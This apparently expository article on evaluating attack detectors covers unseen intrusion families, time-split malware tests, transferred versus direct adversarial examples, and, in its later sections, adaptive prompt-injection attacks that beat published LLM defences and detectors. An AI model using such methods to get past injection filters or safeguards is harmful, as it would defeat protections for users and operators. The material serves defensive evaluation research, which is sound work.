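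Zaro repeated the main experiment on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset, with three runs and without the FT-Transformer. On average, the random forest detected 83.3% of attacks from unseen families, XGBoost 71.0% and the 1D-CNN 28.5%. These rates were still below the 96% or more that each model achieved on altered attacks. But XGBoost detected every password-guessing flow when that family was left out of training, compared with 4.2% in the 2017 data. A result for one unseen family may therefore not hold for the same nominal family on another network.

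### Small changes to known attacks

Zaro let the attacker change 42 of the 82 features the detectors use, mainly those that depend on what the attacker's machine sends and when. Server responses and protocol flags stayed fixed. In the main comparison, each feature could move by at most 0.2 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. For a typical feature, this means multiplying or dividing its value by up to about 1.9.

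Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, use a network's gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would alter the score. FGSM takes one step in the most damaging direction, and PGD takes ten smaller ones. Zaro used both to alter flows against a separate neural network, tested all four detectors on the altered flows, and also ran PGD directly against the two neural detectors. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so Zaro also attacked all four detectors with a search modelled on SimBA, which changes one feature at a time and keeps the change if the detector's score falls.

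A further search, designed for tree ensembles, tried values just above and below the trees' cut-offs and lowered detection only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Zaro then used an exact solver on a sample of flows to look for any permitted combination of changes that would evade the tree ensembles. The solver proved that none existed for at least 99.8% of the flows with the random forest and, to one decimal place, 100% with XGBoost. A weak search therefore does not explain the ensembles' high scores on altered attacks.

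The neural networks' scores depend heavily on how far the features are allowed to change. At a limit of 0.5 standard deviations, which lets a typical feature change by a factor of five, the SimBA search reduced detection to 18.7% for the 1D-CNN and 66.7% for the FT-Transformer. XGBoost still detected 99.3%. Zaro treats this limit as a stress test because few real attackers could change their traffic that much.

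Most of the altered flows could not have existed as real traffic. In a real flow, for example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such rules and found that, averaged over the rules, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke them. Recalculating the dependent features after every step barely changed the tree ensembles' results and changed the neural networks' results by at most 3.4 points. The recalculated flows satisfy the eight rules, but Zaro did not show that any sequence of packets would produce them.

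### Why the tree ensembles resist alteration and miss new families

Both results can be true. Suppose a detector's only rule is to flag every flow with more than 1,000 packets per second, and the known attacks are floods of 10,000. If an attacker halves the rate, the flood is still above the threshold, so the detector catches it. But the detector misses every password-guessing attack that sends five packets per second. Testing more variants of the flood would never reveal these misses, because the variants all stay above the threshold.

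Real detectors have many more features, but the altered attacks likewise stay close to the original ones. A high score means that the detector's boundary is not near those attacks. A new family may lie in a region where the training data contained only benign flows, in which case nothing in training would lead the detector to flag it. Zaro also suggests, without having tested it, that the trees rely heavily on the features that the attacker could not change. If so, the detector could still recognize a modified flood by the server's responses, but this would not help it detect an attack that produces different responses.

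Both tree ensembles score higher than both neural networks on altered attacks and on unseen families. Within each pair, however, the scores on altered attacks are of little use for predicting the scores on unseen families. The random forest and XGBoost are equally robust to alteration but differ by 36 points on unseen families, and the neural network that is more robust to alteration does slightly worse on unseen families. With only four detectors, the overall rank correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of scores is not statistically significant.

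Mixtures of known attacks were not a good substitute for new ones either. Zaro blended the features of flows from two families. The FT-Transformer caught 70.6% of these hybrids and the other three detectors caught over 90%, well above their average rates on real unseen families.

### Five days of traffic and three years of apps

The schedule of the 2017 attacks probably explains why the time split had so little effect. The DDoS attack lasted 20 minutes, so its test flows came from the same tool, machines and target as its training flows, only minutes later. Zaro also split each family separately, so every family in the test set was also in the training set.

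Some tools within a family were new, however. GoldenEye was the last of the four DoS tools to run, and by Engelen and colleagues' flow counts, all of its flows would fall in the latest 30%. They would make up about 15% of the DoS test flows, or some 730 in Zaro's sample. The random forest missed roughly 70 attack flows in the whole test. Even if all of them were GoldenEye flows, it caught about 90% of that tool's traffic, assuming the counts also hold for the version of the dataset Zaro used. This suggests that the detector can detect a new tool whose traffic resembles that of known tools.

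Over longer periods, new families appear, and a time split can change the figure much more. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Under ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid had 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. Cross-validation is likely to put at least one member of every malware family in the training data, but an operator has no examples of a new family when it first appears.

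Earlier researchers had proposed that all training items should predate all test items. Pendlebury and colleagues added that benign and malicious test items must come from the same period, since a detector could otherwise separate them by age, for instance by recognizing newer Android functions. They also required a realistic share of malware in the test, about 10% for Android. With the time order kept correct, MaMaDroid trained on data that was 90% malware had an F1 of 0.30 on a test with 10% malware and 0.96 on a test with 90%. It caught the same share of malware in both tests, but the second had far fewer benign apps to flag by mistake.

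To compare detectors over a whole period, they proposed the area under time (AUT). If f_k is the score in month k and there are N months,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f_k + f_(k+1))/2.

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. A deep-learning detector had the highest AUT for F1 over 24 months, at 0.64, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN. The two had scored about the same in cross-validation, and DREBIN was better in the first few months, so an operator who retrains often might prefer it. However, the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers can perform inconsistently over time, so retraining may not be enough.

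### Separate scores for later files and altered files

Recent malware benchmarks make these distinctions in their results. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files, dated 2017 or earlier, and tested them on a random 10% of that collection and on files from 2019 to 2022, divided into four-month periods. The score for later files is the average F1 over the periods, weighted by the number of files in each so that periods with very few files don't have too much influence. A third score summarizes how many altered malware files a detector still catches as the attacker changes more bytes. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

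| Detector | Random test split | Later files | Altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

On the random split, these five detectors score within 0.02 of one another. NGramConv and BBDnn also do about equally well on later files, but BBDnn does far better on altered ones. Ponte and colleagues suggest that this is partly because BBDnn reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it may not read much of the content that an attacker inserts. That would help BBDnn against these attacks, but it would not help it recognize new malware.

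Time may not explain the whole drop on later files. Those files come from a different collection than the training data, and the best detectors' scores fluctuate from period to period instead of declining steadily. The dates are also uncertain because malware authors can forge the timestamps inside their files. Ponte and colleagues looked for independent dates on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, but found only a third of the files there, and only 7% of those had a usable "first seen" date.

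EXE-Bench also averages the three scores with a speed score to produce an overall ranking. Speed affects the ranking most. Without it, one slow detector moves from 22nd place to 4th, so the separate scores are more useful to an operator who can tolerate slow scans.

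## Attacks carried over from another model

Zaro used a transfer test, with flows that had been altered to fool a separate neural network. Transfer tests take few resources to run and require no access to the classifier under test (the target), but their results depend heavily on which stand-in model (the surrogate) is used.

### How a transfer test works

The evaluator chooses a surrogate model and a set of inputs. A search program with full access to the surrogate changes each input, within fixed limits, to make the surrogate misclassify it. The evaluator then runs the altered inputs through the target model without further changes. The search never uses the target's responses. The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that the target misclassifies.

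Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, use only inputs that the surrogate and all the targets classify correctly before any alteration. Without this filter, ordinary errors would count as successful attacks. If a malware detector already misses 10% of unaltered malicious files, even alterations that have no effect on the detector will appear to succeed about 10% of the time.

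A transfer test gives an upper bound on robustness. Let f be the target, B(x) the set of permitted variants of input x, and x_s the variant found on the surrogate. Because x_s is itself in B(x),

error(f, x_s) ≤ the largest error(f, x′) over all x′ in B(x).

The best attack on the target succeeds at least as often as any transferred set. Suppose 30 of 100 frozen malware files get past a detector. An attacker with access to the detector could send the same 30 and then work on the other 70, so the detector's robustness to that attacker is at most 70% and could be zero. This bound holds only if both attacks have the same limits and face the same threshold. A transfer test that allows 50 changed bytes does not bound the success of a direct attack that may change only five.

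### When a direct attack scores lower

The bound applies to the best possible attack, but an evaluator can measure only the attacks a search finds. A weak search on the target can therefore do worse than a set of attacks transferred from another model. This happened in Wang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 image classifier made more robust by training on attacked images.

| Attack on the robust ResNet-50 | Success rate |
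|---|---|
| P2FA, optimised on the target itself | 2.0% |
| PGD, transferred from a robust ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% |
| PGD, optimised on the target itself | 32.2% |

PGD is the standard gradient attack, which Zaro also used, and P2FA is a newer method designed to produce attacks that transfer. Running only P2FA on the target would give a lower success rate than the transfer test. The choice of attack mattered even more on an ordinary ResNet-50 when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label. Seven methods with full access to the model and the same limit on changes had success rates ranging from 0% to 99.4%.

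A search can also fail because the gradients it follows are wrong or zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that classifiers for voting ballots were often so confident that numerical rounding reduced the gradient to zero, which made them look robust. Modifying the loss function, the quantity that the attack tries to increase, solved the problem.

*Fluently Lying* (2026) calls transferred attacks that outperform direct ones the primary sign of such misleading gradients. The absence of this sign is only weak evidence that the gradients are reliable. OPS, another method designed for transfer, directly fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 13.4% of images, more than any transferred attack did under the same limits but less than half as many as PGD did directly. An evaluator can at least prevent the direct success rate from falling below the transfer rate by starting the direct search from the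 transferred inputs and keeping the best variant of each.

### The budget and the surrogate in image tests

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on 500 images. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose. The two kinds are the same for a detector with two classes, because the only wrong label available is "benign".

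The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change an image. Each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 255, and a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 4, while 16/255 allows changes of up to 16. The table shows average success against ordinary classifiers (those not specially trained to be robust), excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | Surrogate | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
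|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| OPS | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| OPS | Ordinary ConvNeXt-B | 95.5% | – | – |
| PGD | Robust Swin-B | 78.5% | – | – |

The smaller budget reduced the average for OPS from 71.9% to 14.3%, with the same surrogate and the same three targets. Although 14.3% was the highest average at the smaller budget, comparing it with the 78.5% for the robust Swin-B does not isolate the effect of the budget, because the attacks, surrogates and targets also differ. The 78.5% covers the same three targets plus the ordinary ResNet-50, which was the surrogate for the 14.3%. One of the three shared targets, the ordinary Swin-B, also has the same architecture as the robust Swin-B surrogate and was fooled by that surrogate's attacks 95.6% of the time.

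The choice of surrogate has an even larger effect. PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255 fooled the ordinary ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B 6.2% of the time on average when made on the ordinary ResNet-50, and 78.3% of the time when made on the robust Swin-B. An evaluator could truthfully report either number as the average success rate of transferred PGD attacks against these classifiers.

Wang and colleagues prefer the smaller budget because, they argue, high rates at 16/255 may partly reflect damage to the image, which would lower any classifier's accuracy, rather than a weakness that the models share. The size of the change alone cannot explain the 78.3%, since the attacks from the ResNet-50 had the same budget and rarely worked. But robust classifiers are most sensitive to the parts of an image that show the object, so attacks made on them may damage the object itself. Showing the altered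 images to people would help settle whether the objects are still recognizable.

### Robust targets need robust surrogates

Attacks made on an ordinary surrogate make a robust target look much more robust than it is. At 4/255, seven attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% to 2.2% of images, compared with 32.2% for direct PGD. Testing the robust model only with these transferred attacks would overstate its robustness by at least 30 percentage points, even though surrogate and target share an architecture. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites earlier research that also found that attacks made on non-robust networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones.

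Attacks transferred from robust surrogates succeed more often, but still far less often than direct attacks. Across all pairs of four robust classifiers, transferred PGD attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average at 4/255, while direct attacks on the same classifiers averaged 30.2%. Wang and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the direct rate to account for targets that are hard to attack by any method. Attacks from the robust Swin-B fooled the robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time and direct attacks did so 42.0% of the time, a ratio of about a third. If the direct attack is weak, this ratio will be too high.

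The transferred attacks preserved most of the ranking. ConvNeXt-B was the most robust of the four models and ViT-B the least under both direct and transferred attacks. ResNet-50 and Swin-B were nearly tied under direct attack, at 32.2% and 32.4%, but Swin-B looked more robust under transfer, at 4.7% compared with 7.1% for ResNet-50.

The most robust surrogate may not be the best one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers of small images by robustness, divided them into ten groups and used a representative of each as a surrogate. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks was between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attack methods, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be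 statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also compared only defended models, whereas the large differences in Wang and colleagues' results are between defended and ordinary models.

The surrogate also matters for defences that clean an image before classifying it. Attacks beat one such defence, DiffPure, 7.4% of the time when made using a simple averaging filter and 63.6% when made using a cleaner of the same type as DiffPure. Wang and colleagues did not study detectors and do not expect them to share weaknesses in the same way, so these percentages should not be applied to malware or prompt-injection detectors.

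### The same file classifier, retrained

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured transfer to Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify the file types of e-mail attachments. Gmail sends each attachment to a malware scanner that specialises in its type, so if Magika is wrong, a malicious file may go to a scanner that was not built for it. The researchers tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 types. They counted an attack as successful if Magika misidentified the file, and measured the budget as the number of bytes changed.

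At the time, Gmail used the same Magika weights that Google had published, so an attacker could optimise directly on the deployed model without access to Google's systems. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough for over half the files, and changing ten succeeded about 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues then retrained Magika with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Ten-byte attacks made on one retrained model fooled another only 35% of the time.

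The gap may be wider than these figures suggest, because the study also reports a 90% direct success rate for only five bytes. The retrained model had the same design and similar training data, so the lower transfer rate is no reason to think it would resist a direct attack any better.

The advantage shrinks when the attacker trains several surrogates and looks for changes that fool all of them. Nasr and colleagues report that even one additional surrogate helps noticeably, and that as more are added, the success rate approaches that of a direct attack and fewer bytes are needed. A single surrogate with a different architecture did worse than one with the same architecture, but a varied collection of surrogates recovered some of the loss. When the target also read slightly different parts of each file, attackers who trained up to 4,096 surrogates raised their success rate above 90%. A transfer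 test with one surrogate therefore measures robustness only against an attacker who trains a single model.

One defence in the study could improve the transfer figure without changing the deployed classifier. The developer keeps the deployed model private and fine-tunes the public version so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. Attacks made on the public version then transfer to the private model less often. The benefit shrank when the attacker fine-tuned more surrogates in the same way.

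Google eventually deployed a different defence, which scrambles the input with a secret key before classification. An attacker with 512 surrogates reached only 20% success with 50 changed bytes. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes errors. A control set of random changes of the same size would show how often that happens. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with direct access to the defended model do better, so its robustness to them is at most 80%.

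### Surrogates from another year

A surrogate may also be older or newer than the target. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured this age gap for Android malware detectors. Seven classifier designs, three feature sets and two training years (2021 and 2022) gave 42 configurations, and the study tested every pairing of surrogate and target, 1,764 in all. The surrogate and target were always trained on separate samples. The test malware came from the year after the target's training year and included only apps that all the classifiers detected before the apps were altered.

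One study compared two attackers that learn on the same surrogate model and are allowed to make the same changes to an app. The first sends the target apps that already evade the surrogate and does not change them afterwards. The second applies a strategy learned on the surrogate, sees the target's verdict after each submission, and may submit up to 20 versions of each app.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Frozen apps | With queries | Average queries |
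|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples only | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Classifier design | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Features | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| Year, design and features | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| All pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% | 7.4 |

A difference in training year did not reduce either attacker's success, while a different design or feature set reduced that of the frozen apps by 15 to 17 points. An attacker with last year's copy of a detector may therefore be nearly as dangerous as one with a current copy. The evidence covers only a one-year gap and apps from Google Play, so a larger gap could still matter.

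The querying attacker's success across all pairings rose from 70.0% on malware from the target's training year to 78.7% on malware from one year later and 89.4% on malware from two years later. Success also rose, from 78.8% to 94.1%, when McFadden and colleagues required at least four antivirus scanners, instead of two, to flag an app before they labelled it malware. They attribute this second increase to better surrogates and a larger test set.

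Detectors differ widely, which the averages don't show. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, let through only 4.2% of the frozen apps when the surrogate differed in year, design and features, a result that on its own would make it look almost immune to evasion. The querying attacker succeeded 41.1% of the time with the same surrogates and 90.2% with surrogates that shared DRMD's design and features.

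Feedback and extra tries both add to the querying attacker's advantage. On average, this attacker outperforms the frozen apps within three queries. An operator who blocks a sender after the first alert would therefore remove most or all of the advantage, unless the attacker can open another account.

### Where frozen attacks are useful

A transfer test is appropriate for an attacker who can neither obtain the model nor see its decisions. Such attackers are less common than a model's secrecy suggests, because the decisions of a secret model can still be visible. For example, anyone can email an attachment to their own second account and see whether it arrives, as Nasr and colleagues did with Google's permission. When attackers can't get this feedback, the evaluator should still train several surrogates of different designs, as a determined attacker would, and report the highest success rate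 among them.

Frozen attacks are also a quick way to check a new version of a detector for regressions. Wang and colleagues took about 2.3 minutes per image to generate attacks on an image-cleaning defence, or roughly 19 hours for 500 images if generated one after another. Once the attacks exist, testing another version requires only classifying the attacked images again.

Running both versions on the same attacks also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 independent attacks. The new one catches 30 of those but misses 50 that the old one caught, so it misses 120 in total. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time. If each version were instead tested on its own set of 1,000 attacks, a difference of at least 20 misses would occur about 15% of the time.

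If a new version misses more attacks than the old one, that is a good reason to hold back its release. Fewer misses are weak evidence of improvement, especially if the developer made the attacks on the old version. In the Magika study, changing the random seed alone reduced the attacks' success rate from about 90% to 35%. To compare two versions fairly, the developer can make the attacks on a third model trained separately from both, and should also run a new search for attacks against the version to be released.

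## Language-model defences retested by attackers who adapted to them

Running a fresh search against the system under test takes more work than replaying old attacks, and most developers of language-model defences skip it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did it for twelve published defences. Most of the twelve had first reported attack success rates near zero, and most had rates above 90% in the retest. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. (It is separate from the Magika study, whose first author is also called Nasr.)

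Defences for image classifiers had also looked robust until attackers adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues recall that attackers regularly broke image defences from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. They cite, among others, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr and colleagues (2020). For images, an automatic search that needs little computation can fit an attack to a defence better than a person can. Automatic searches against language models are slower and less dependable, and skilled people still often beat them. Many developers therefore test with fixed collections of old attacks or with generic searches on small budgets.

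### What the attackers could see and how often they could try

Eight of the twelve defences were tested against an automated attacker on AgentDojo, the agent benchmark that Liu also used. The retest covered 80 scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacker had up to 800 tries per scenario. After each try, it received the agent's output and a score from 1 to 10 for how close it had come to its goal. If the defence included a detector, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score and verdict. A scenario counted as a loss for the defence if any try succeeded.

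An automated attacker tested the other four defences, with five tries per session and 32 sessions per item. It received the system's output and a score after every try, and it also had the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. One of the four was tested again by an attacker with access to the model's internals.

More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and whether each attempt had succeeded, but they were not told that a defence might be present.

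### Eight defences that change the model or its prompt

Eight of the defences are not detectors placed around the model, and the table gives figures for five of them. For Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON, both figures come from the retest, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model and one standard AgentDojo template as the fixed attack.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
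|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | near zero | over 80% |

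MetaSecAlign's developers reported the 2% figure, while Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the fixed template. The two figures for Data Sentinel are different measures. The first is the share of attacks it missed, and the second is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task instead of the user's, which was about the same as with no defence. The remaining three defences are RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, and Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on attack examples. The adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ.

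According to the paper, fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. That figure comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model that already resists the fixed attack template. With Gemini, the template succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 30% with no defence, so Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack.

The success rate of adaptive attacks also depends on the model used with the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences with each of four models on AgentDojo, and the attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios for 14 of the 28 combinations. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios with a defence and 75% without one. The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so even a useless defence tested with that model and template would have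 had a reported attack success rate of 0%.

### Four detectors in front of the same agent

The other four defences are detectors, which screen text going into or out of the model. Three are released classifiers from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and the developers of PIGuard, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor. The figures below are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the median number of tries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the attacker never succeeded.

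| Detector | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Three of the detectors did not look strong against the fixed attack either. PromptGuard lowered the attack's success rate by just four points. Only PIGuard stopped the fixed attack in every scenario, and the adaptive attacker still got past it in 71% of them.

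These rates count only attacks that got past the detector and also made the agent carry out the attacker's goal. The detectors' miss rates would also include attacks that got past the detector but didn't make the agent carry out that goal.

PIGuard was still the hardest of the four to beat, and the gap is probably not due to chance. With 80 scenarios, a rate of 71% has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 80%. But the agent completed barely half as many user tasks with PIGuard as without it, probably because of the high false alarm rate Liu measured on clean tool outputs. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' remaining robustness would survive tuning to an acceptable false positive rate. In Liu's test, PIGuard's detection of fixed injections did not survive such tuning.

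The human competition produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors, but its success rates are hard to interpret. In one pair of challenges on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. The detector probably did not help the attackers. Different people may have entered the two challenges, and the scoring rewarded participants for shortening an attack that already worked, so one successful attack could lead to many more successful submissions. The share of challenges solved by at least one participant is not inflated by these repeated successes, but it rises with the number of participants.

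### Better tries as well as more of them

The fixed template gets one try per scenario and the adaptive attacker gets up to 800, so the number of tries alone could explain part of the gap between them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of extra tries.

Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model does a task, such as scoring a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets, while another language model tries to make it break a rule. Code checks the output. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and keeps its earlier inputs, the defender's responses and the scorer's feedback in memory, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked and defended in every combination, five times per scenario, for 945 contests in total.

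| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns use the same recorded contests and differ only in the round at which counting stops. Success was still rising at round 15, a limit that Jain and colleagues chose to save computing time. In their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, they gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The difference is about 13 of the 945 contests, which is small compared with the effect of the extra rounds.

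Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios to test how much feedback helped the attacker. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 contests (36%). An attacker with the same 15 tries but no history succeeded in none of 36. With so few contests, the true success rate without feedback could be as high as about 10%, but that is still well below 36%.

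Giving the defender memory had the opposite effect. In a separate control, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender without memory and in 17 of 54 against one that remembered earlier rounds. A detector that scores each input separately resembles the defender without memory. An operator who links repeated attempts from the same sender may therefore reduce the attacker's success without changing the detector, although the control tested language models rather than detectors.

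The overall rates hide large differences between scenarios. When the defender had to protect a password, attackers obtained it from Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 repeat contests and from Gemini in 3. When the defender had to decide whether to accept a research paper, attackers succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and against Opus in none. A test limited to the first round would have missed both weaknesses.

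Jain and colleagues also used live attackers to test a simple defence, a paragraph telling the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the defence reduced successful attacks from 110 of 270 contests to 70 of 270. Successes fell from 13 of 45 to none in the paper-acceptance scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

### Replaying the attacks that worked

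After an adaptive test, a developer may want to save the successful attacks and reuse them on later versions. Jain and colleagues tested how well this works by saving the input sequences from 62 successful contests and replaying each one three times against each of the three models.

A saved sequence succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) when replayed against the model it had originally beaten. The drop from 100% does not mean that the model had become more robust, because language models usually respond with some randomness and the replay used a stricter definition of success. A developer who replays old successes on a changed model therefore also needs to replay them on the unchanged model and compare the two rates.

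Against the other two models, saved sequences succeeded in only 44 of 372 trials, or 11.8%. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker who can search adaptively has no reason to settle for inputs that are easy to find on a weaker model. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for layered safeguards, where transferred attacks succeeded 33% of the time and attacks aimed at the pipeline itself succeeded 71% of the time.

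### Competition attacks and curated collections

Attacks written against a live defence are also of different types from those in standard test sets. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct injection texts and labelled several thousand of them using a taxonomy called PIAtlas. It sorts injections into six classes by how the text gets a model to follow its instructions, regardless of the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. An injection can belong to several classes.

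Widely used agent benchmarks cover only part of this range of attacks. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition against defended e-mail assistants, attackers favoured mechanisms that are underrepresented in curated benchmarks. A detector could therefore do well on a benchmark and still miss the attacks people try after a defence blocks their first ideas. This comparison is observational, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference, and the competition's setting and rules may also have influenced what people wrote.

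Adding competition submissions to a test set does not necessarily make it harder, because most of them failed. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their objective. If an evaluator pools them all, a detector's score mainly reflects attacks that did not work on the systems they were written for. An evaluator interested in dangerous attacks can report the successful 2% separately, although even those are fixed texts that beat a different defence.

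### Training on frozen attacks and on fresh ones

Developers also train defences on fixed attacks, and this can fail in the same way as testing on them. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) includes a control experiment that shows how badly this can fail. Its classifiers use census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An attacker may change six numeric features, such as age and weekly working hours, by a limited number of standard deviations.

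Rivas and Frank trained each kind of classifier in three ways. The first used only the original records. The second added ten altered copies of the data, made in advance to fool a frozen classifier trained in the ordinary way. The third made new alterations throughout training to fool the classifier in its current state. They then ran a new attack on each finished classifier. The table shows the share of correct predictions that the attack turned into wrong ones.

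| Training data | Logistic regression, budget 0.1 | Logistic regression, budget 0.3 | Small neural network, budget 0.1 | Small neural network, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 3.68% | 14.33% | 5.26% | 18.64% |
| Frozen attacks | 15.44% | 46.80% | 45.96% | 93.61% |
| Fresh attacks | 0.77% | 2.37% | 0.84% | 3.30% |

At a budget of 0.1, the attack success rate for logistic regression was 15.44% after training on frozen copies and 0.77% after training on fresh attacks. Training on frozen copies was worse than training on no attacks. A test without an attacker would not have revealed this for the neural network, because the least robust version had slightly higher balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) than the others, at 78.6% with frozen copies, 78.3% with no attacks and 77.5% with fresh ones.

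The classifier may have learned a shortcut, though Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation. The frozen attacks shift high earners' features in one direction and low earners' in the other, so the direction of the shift reveals the label. A classifier that learns to use this direction will do well on the frozen copies, but a new attacker can make the opposite shift and push it toward the wrong answer. Fresh attacks change with the classifier, so they give it no fixed pattern to learn.

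The experiment used one dataset unrelated to security, and only averages over the runs remain for the frozen copies. It does not show that training on old attacks always does harm. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on injections prepared in advance, improved on the original in the retest by Nasr and colleagues. The fixed template's success rate fell from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive attack's fell only from 100% to 96%. The median number of tries before a success rose from 14 to 37, so the training slowed adaptive attacks but rarely prevented them.

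### Objections to adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a detector's confidence scores and 800 tries, and operators can object that no real attacker would get either. They reply that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, because they want to learn whether the defence holds, not how much effort it takes to break. Real attackers could also easily get the scores for three of the four detectors, since anyone can download those classifiers. Secrecy helped MELON only a little. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. The people in the competition succeeded without receiving any scores from the detectors.

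The number of tries is a stronger argument in the operator's favor. Against detectors on Gemini, a typical successful attack took 21 to 46 tries, and an operator who suspends an account after a few alerts could stop many such attacks. The retest does not measure how many, because its attackers never lost access. Reporting attack success rates after 1, 10, 100 and 800 tries would let operators look up the rate for the number of tries they allow.

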